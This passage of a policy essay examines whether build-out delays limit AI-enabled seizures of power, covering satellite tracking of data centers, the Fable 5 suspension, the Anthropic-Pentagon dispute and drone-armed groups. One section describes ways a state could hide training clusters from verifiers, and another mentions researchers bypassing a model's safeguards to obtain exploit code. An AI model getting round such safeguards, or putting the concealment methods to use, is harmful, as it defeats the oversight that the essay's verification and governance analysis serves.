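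Most estimates are rougher. About 80% of them should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true power, so if the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140. The researchers once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the model doesn't cover them.

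Missing sites are a bigger problem than wrong estimates. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracks held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's *data centers* have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computers, and most are in the United States. Smaller sites and sites in countries that don't publish permits are the most likely to be missing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also uses satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Governments can track sites better than either organization because they have their own satellites and spies.

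A large site is visible even when its permits are secret. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and projects 351 megawatts by early 2028. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival that spots the cleared land may have a year or more to respond.

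### Hiding a data center

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. Aircraft carrier reactors can produce that much, so a state might power a hidden site without using the grid.

A hostile government could also split the cluster into thirteen sites of 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, so thirteen more would be hard to pick out. Still smaller sites could be mistaken for hospitals or cold-storage warehouses, which also draw steady power. Power records would help rivals identify the sites, but the government's utilities wouldn't hand them over. Training one model across many small sites is harder than training it at a single large one, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers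 are getting better at it.

A state could try to hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds this technically feasible for a 100,000-chip training run, but very expensive because the hardware needs constant repair. Satellites would probably detect the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to find. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and builders could pass off the digging as mining.

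However a state hides a build-up, it still needs the chips and people who know about them. Spies and whistleblowers may therefore be the best way to find a hidden site.

### A model that stays inside the company

Satellite images of a data center don't show whether its chips are serving customers or running the owner's research agents. Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses a site, or how much of it they use. If a company moved most of its chips from customers to a priority project, the images would look the same, and customers might blame the slower service on a shortage.

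Even the victim of an attack may not know whose models are responsible, as Hugging Face didn't until OpenAI came forward.

Foreign governments may learn of a build-up before the public does. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. If they are right, a company's rivals abroad could know about its best model while its own country's legislature didn't.

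### The bomb that Stalin knew about

The Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, cost about $2 billion and built whole towns, yet most Americans first heard of it after Hiroshima. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it in April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

Soviet intelligence had known about work on an atomic bomb since 1941, when a source in London passed on British papers about its feasibility. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the two governments must be working on a weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test.

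Soviet spies in London reported on Allied bomb research in 1941, but early notice didn't bring a quick response. The Soviet program stayed small until Hiroshima, and the first Soviet test came in August 1949, eight years after the report. Historians usually credit the spies with saving a year or two. The program spent much of the remaining time finding uranium and building reactors. The Americans were worse at watching their rival. In September 1949, after the test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

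The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but it did not gain control of the Soviet Union or stop it from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The United States had very few atomic bombs in the first years after the Second World War. David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that it had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, all unassembled. Assembling one took 39 people more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. Even a larger stockpile might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee of American officers reviewed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the leadership surrender or to stop the Red Army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

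Other reasons were political. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin took care to look unafraid so that the Americans would gain nothing from hinting at the weapon. American voters wanted their soldiers home and were unlikely to back an unprovoked war. A few people did want to exploit the monopoly, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of the bomb.

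The Soviet response was slow, but turning the monopoly into control would have taken even longer, so the usable delay was still positive. It is impossible to say how much the shortage of bombs mattered and how much American reluctance did, since Truman never tried to conquer the Soviet Union.

The comparison with AI may understate the leader's advantage in some ways and overstate it in others. Factories had to make each bomb from scarce material, while a company can copy a model onto every suitable chip it has. A sufficiently capable AI might also help design its successor or run an occupied city, which a bomb couldn't do. These differences favor the leader. But the Soviet Union still needed mines and reactors after it received Fuchs's papers, whereas a thief with enough chips could use stolen model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) at once. A laboratory where AI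 does most of the research would, however, give spies few people to recruit compared with a project that has 100,000 workers.

### Could a lead between states be decisive?

A country that wants to impose its will on a nuclear power has to make the expected harm from retaliation bearable. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI can do this (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026).

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could probably defeat a nuclear deterrent. He expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles in their silos, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. None of this equipment exists, and the interceptors depend on the explosive industrial growth he predicts, so most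 of his case, with superhuman hacking the main exception, is still subject to the delays in building things.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. With a constant doubling time, a fixed head start keeps the leader the same multiple ahead. If growth itself accelerates, the multiple rises. Their toy example uses an economy of size

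E = e^(t²)

where t is time in arbitrary units. A leader one unit ahead is larger by a factor of e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, even though the follower is on exactly the same path. The leader could also use its advantage to claim mineral supplies, power sites or space on the high seas before others see their value. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a few years might pass before extra AI research turns into new technology. Acceleration would then start later, and a follower could use those years too.

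The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt that the advantage would come quickly. They found that electricity's effects on armed forces were broad but delayed, and favored countries with a strong electrical industry. Drawing on their work, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that there may be no level at which a country could dominate a rival one level behind.

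They also think a large lead would be hard to keep. Copying a frontier model costs less than building one, and they judge AI companies' security to be at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can stop the best-resourced state attackers. Aschenbrenner shares the concern about theft and expects China to steal American algorithms, or the models themselves, unless the laboratories lock down very soon. So the two sides disagree less than it seems. A decisive lead needs both fast acceleration and much better security, and the laboratories have not yet shown that they can keep a determined state out.

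### Months behind, with far fewer chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so the gaps may have changed. They also compare only released models, so a company that holds back its best system has a longer lead than they show.

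A seven-month lag is half the 14 months the drone faction needed when it already had its fleet, but longer than the five or six months it might need if its crews already used the software every day.

An equally good model doesn't give a rival equal power, because the number of copies it can run depends on its chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as the Chinese chipmaker Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying these figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The Inner Mongolian site has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, xAI's largest data center. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so the gap between the two countries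 is smaller than the gap between the two chipmakers. Still, a Chinese laboratory that matched an American model after seven months might be able to run only a fraction as many copies.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter each other with this threat, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would spy on the others' AI projects and threaten to disable any that came close to giving its owner dominance. A state could begin covertly, by spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often, and would attack data centers physically only if that failed. The threat depends on every project staying vulnerable, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses kept both superpowers vulnerable.

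Deterrence of this kind needs a red line that others can monitor, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Its example is training a model with some advanced level of hacking skill, which satellites cannot see. Security also has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage the project. If laboratories adopt the security that Aschenbrenner wants, it will be too strong for this deterrence to work.

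Timing is even harder. If the United States had relied on the CIA's forecast to sabotage the Soviet bomb just before its completion, it would have acted almost four years too late. Attacking a data center would also do little about a finished model if its owner kept copies elsewhere.

Leaders would have to decide quickly, too. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the 13-day Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, wrote that with only 24 hours the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

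Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that sabotage could halt work at a particular data center almost immediately. They give this as one reason a decisive lead is hard to get, but they also list preventive war among the catastrophes a race could cause.

### Promising not to use the lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather see countries hold back, and they model the choice as a game. If neither country races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because in their table a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

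Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it gained the lead anyway. It could try to convince rivals that it would never threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to. It could make public pledges, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or tighten the legal limits on going to war. Some stronger measures might make an attack that threatened a rival's survival extremely difficult, though many of them depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

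An American pledge to forgo dominance is believable if breaking it would hurt the United States more than dominance would benefit it. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties are large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states would have few ways to punish a country that already dominated them. Even a sincere pledge may not last, since a new president could want something different, and the same president could change course once dominance was within reach.

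There is more hope of avoiding a preventive war if rivals are unsure about the danger. Suppose a rival puts the chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage at 50%, the chance that the United States would be the one to get it at 50%, and the chance that it would then use it against the rival at 40%. The combined risk is 10%. If a US promise of restraint cuts the last figure to 10%, the combined risk falls to 2.5%, and a rival that would start a preventive war only if the risk exceeded 5% would hold back. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an imperfect promise can be enough.

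Aschenbrenner would make the promise at a worse time. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, including a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. By then the first two chances would be close to 100%, so the same promise would leave China facing a risk of about 10%, twice what the rival in the example would tolerate.

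## Do delays help incumbent states or their challengers?

Delays should favor incumbents, who already control a state or its forces, over challengers such as companies, factions, movements and rival states. If robots, weapons and chip factories take years to build, a group that already has an army and a tax office starts well ahead of one that has neither. But armies and ministries are slow to adopt new tools, and a few dozen people can learn to use cheap drones in weeks.

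### What five actors hold and what slows them

| Actor | What it already has | What slows it down | What it can waive or skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Police, soldiers, databases, a budget, legal authority | Courts, the legislature, reluctant staff, a lack of machines that could replace them | The government's own rules on buying, testing and permits |
| Military faction | Soldiers, weapons, radios | Winning over other units; running the country afterwards | Safety rules within its own units |
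| AI company | Leading models, chips, engineers, sometimes a huge audience | It has no weapons or police, and it needs suppliers, customers and the government's permission | Its own safety rules; other uses of its chips |
| Small armed group | Committed members, cheap drones, downloadable models | Money, numbers, holding territory | Procurement, testing and the law |
| Rival state | Its own army, factories and spies | Fewer good chips; its opponent's nuclear weapons | Its own regulations and part of its citizens' consumption |

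The head of government has the most assets and can waive the most requirements. In the drone example, starting with an existing fleet cut the conversion time from 36 months to 14. A president or defense minister might already have that fleet, while an AI company or a small armed group would have to buy one first.

Delay also hurts anyone who needs secrecy. Suppose a plot has a 5% chance of exposure each month. It has about a 49% chance of staying secret for 14 months, but only 16% for 36 months. A president who buys drones through an approved budget doesn't need secrecy until he misuses them. A military faction is in between, because it has weapons but can't openly order more.

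### The government switches off Fable 5

Incumbents can also stop a challenger directly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the company was withdrawing both models from every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

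The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after losing it.

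A single letter was therefore enough to remove a model within hours from a service with hundreds of millions of users. It worked that quickly because customers reach Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners run. Nobody could have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. The letter also worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A company trying to seize power might refuse, but it would then have to keep its electricity, bank accounts and staff while defying the government.

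The directive is weaker evidence about a company that keeps its best model to itself. The government heard about the flaw because Amazon's researchers could use Fable 5, and an internal model might never lead to such a report. The directive also left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models, so a plot among them could have continued.

The government also gained from the episode. Anthropic promised it expanded access to its strongest models before release, with staff and computing power for testing. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Early testing helps officials find dangers before criminals do, but it also means a government can have a model before its citizens do and decide when they get it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune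 (2026) listed as one risk to that plan that the government might turn its models off again.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had a harder time dropping a supplier it already depended on. In fall 2025 it asked Anthropic for the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions in its terms for military customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest record of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

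On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

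At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to stop. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense.

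Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures, 27 days after Trump's order. On August 27, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She never required the Pentagon to use Claude.

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that exclusion on April 8 and upheld it on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts could disagree because the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. One of the three appeals judges dissented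 because she thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government "only had to win once". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

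| Attempt to stop someone | Time to take effect | What undid it |
|---|---|---|
| The government suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Hours | The government lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Trump orders agencies to drop Claude | Hours to about a week | A judge suspended the order after 27 days |
| The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its contracts | Up to 180 days to remove Claude | Nothing, as of late November 2026 |
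| Anthropic forbids two military uses of Claude | Only as a contract term, with no technical enforcement | The Pentagon refused to renew it and changed suppliers |

Anthropic had far less power over the Pentagon than the Pentagon had over Anthropic. The company couldn't see what soldiers typed into Claude, and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery. An official warned in March that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later dropped that claim.

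The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control of training, which shapes what a model will refuse to do. That control gives Anthropic real influence, and a hidden loyalty would also be introduced through training. But every supplier trains its own models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. If the Pentagon switched suppliers, it would still have to trust the new one.

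In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold vital technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. That is a serious argument for keeping companies out of military decisions. But it supports buying from several suppliers better than it supports punishing one, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

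Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors never raised such concerns. One company's refusal could therefore delay the Pentagon only for as long as it took to install a competitor's model. If every leading company had refused, the Pentagon would have had to keep using models that were falling behind, because Anthropic can't update a delivered model, only replace it with a new one.

Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might not have been able to afford the same refusal.

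### Armed groups with cheap drones

Incumbents have less of an advantage when the tools are cheap. As adoption-capacity theory predicts, armed groups have adopted drones quickly. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul and wounded two French soldiers. Within months the group was regularly dropping grenades from hobby drones. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped one day when 70 drones were in the air. Iraqi police soon began dropping grenades from drones too, and the government retook Mosul in July 2017.

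The opponents of Myanmar's military government did better. After the 2021 coup, they built drones from commercial and 3D-printed parts, and in October 2023 an alliance of rebel armies began an offensive that relied heavily on them. By August 2024 they had captured the city of Lashio and the army's regional headquarters there. The army then bought Chinese drones and jammers in large numbers and began to retake towns. It got Lashio back in April 2025, in good part because China put pressure on the rebels.

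The army noticed the attack immediately (Tn = 0), and its response took roughly 18 months. The rebels would have needed far longer than that to reach the capital and replace the government, so the army's usable delay was positive despite its slow start.

Syria is the best case for challengers. The Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had its own drone unit, began an offensive on November 27, 2024, and captured Damascus 11 days later. But the group had governed much of Idlib province for years and had thousands of trained fighters. The Syrian army mostly declined to fight, and its Russian and Iranian allies were busy with other wars. Drones helped, but the army's collapse probably mattered more, as it would in any coup.

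Armed groups can also gain coercive leverage without taking a capital. The Houthis, who already ruled much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and traffic through the Suez Canal roughly halved the following year. They had Iranian weapons as well as cheap drones, so a new group without a sponsor would find this harder.

The evidence on AI itself is thinner. In 2024 Islamic State supporters published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, which saved them the cost of a studio but did not gain them territory. A stronger sign came from crime in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a single hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Ukraine's cheap AI guidance modules suggest that price won't be a lasting barrier to armed groups using AI in drones.

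These cases support the argument that challengers can adopt new weapons quickly more than the argument that doing so helps them take control. Small groups got useful weapons quickly, but large armies copied them within a year or two. The groups that won already had fighters, territory or the backing of a state. A more capable AI could change this if it supplied the planning and administration that small groups lack, but someone would still have to physically control territory.

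### Would an authoritarian state build faster?

Delays also affect rival states differently. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to build industry with it. The most likely reason they could is that an authoritarian government can cut consumption without losing an election. It can also move a village to build a power plant.

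Binder's doubling times, 2.2 years with consumption and 1.2 without it, give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a democracy grows at the slower rate, and an authoritarian rival with an economy of the same size starts a year later but grows at the faster one. The rival catches up 2.2 years after the democracy began, when both economies have doubled once. If the democracy has a three-year lead, the rival catches up after 6.6 years, when both have grown eightfold. No government can cut consumption to zero, so the real gap in growth rates would be smaller and the rival would take longer to catch up.

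Authoritarian states may avoid some delays but adopt technology badly in other ways. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow accepts that China can put an AI system into government use without public debate, but argues that mistakes then multiply because nobody independent can challenge them. She cites China's Covid tracking apps, whose false alarms trapped people in lockdowns. She adds that researchers censor themselves and that companies know the state can requisition their technology. The essay offers little evidence of how much any of this slows China down.

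In 1958 Mao Zedong's government set out to double China's steel output within a year. Villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces, and officials reported success. Much of the metal was useless, and the labor taken from the fields contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. A modern state with sensors in every factory would be harder to deceive, but officials would still have reasons to file false reports.

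Orders from the top probably work best for building things a planner can count and inspect, such as power plants and robots, and less well for working out how to use them. An industrial explosion needs many power plants and robots, so authoritarian states could have an advantage for a while. China's lead in industrial robots is not strong evidence of this, since China is also the world's largest manufacturer. Russia is authoritarian too, but its factories install far fewer robots than American ones. Democracies can give orders in an emergency as well, as the United States did when it stopped the sale of new cars in 1942.

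### Outsiders and officeholders

Delays in buying weapons, building factories and getting chips protect a government from outsiders, and so does its power to stop a company within hours. If a company or an armed group were close to seizing power, most people would want officials to be able to suspend its models the same day.

Delays do much less to protect citizens from a leader who already holds office than from a challenger. The leader also has the power to suspend a model, and could use it against the AI services his opponents rely on while leaving his own agencies' access alone. The flawed command structure Davidson describes is dangerous for the same reason, since the machines would already belong to the state.

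The delays an officeholder faces come mostly from other people, such as soldiers who stall, judges who rule within weeks, and suppliers who refuse. In Anthropic's case, the judge protected the company from a government-wide ban but couldn't make the Pentagon accept the company's two limits. Anthropic had objected that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible. If that is right, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" permits much of that surveillance. Congress could write the two limits into law, but the president they would bind could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.
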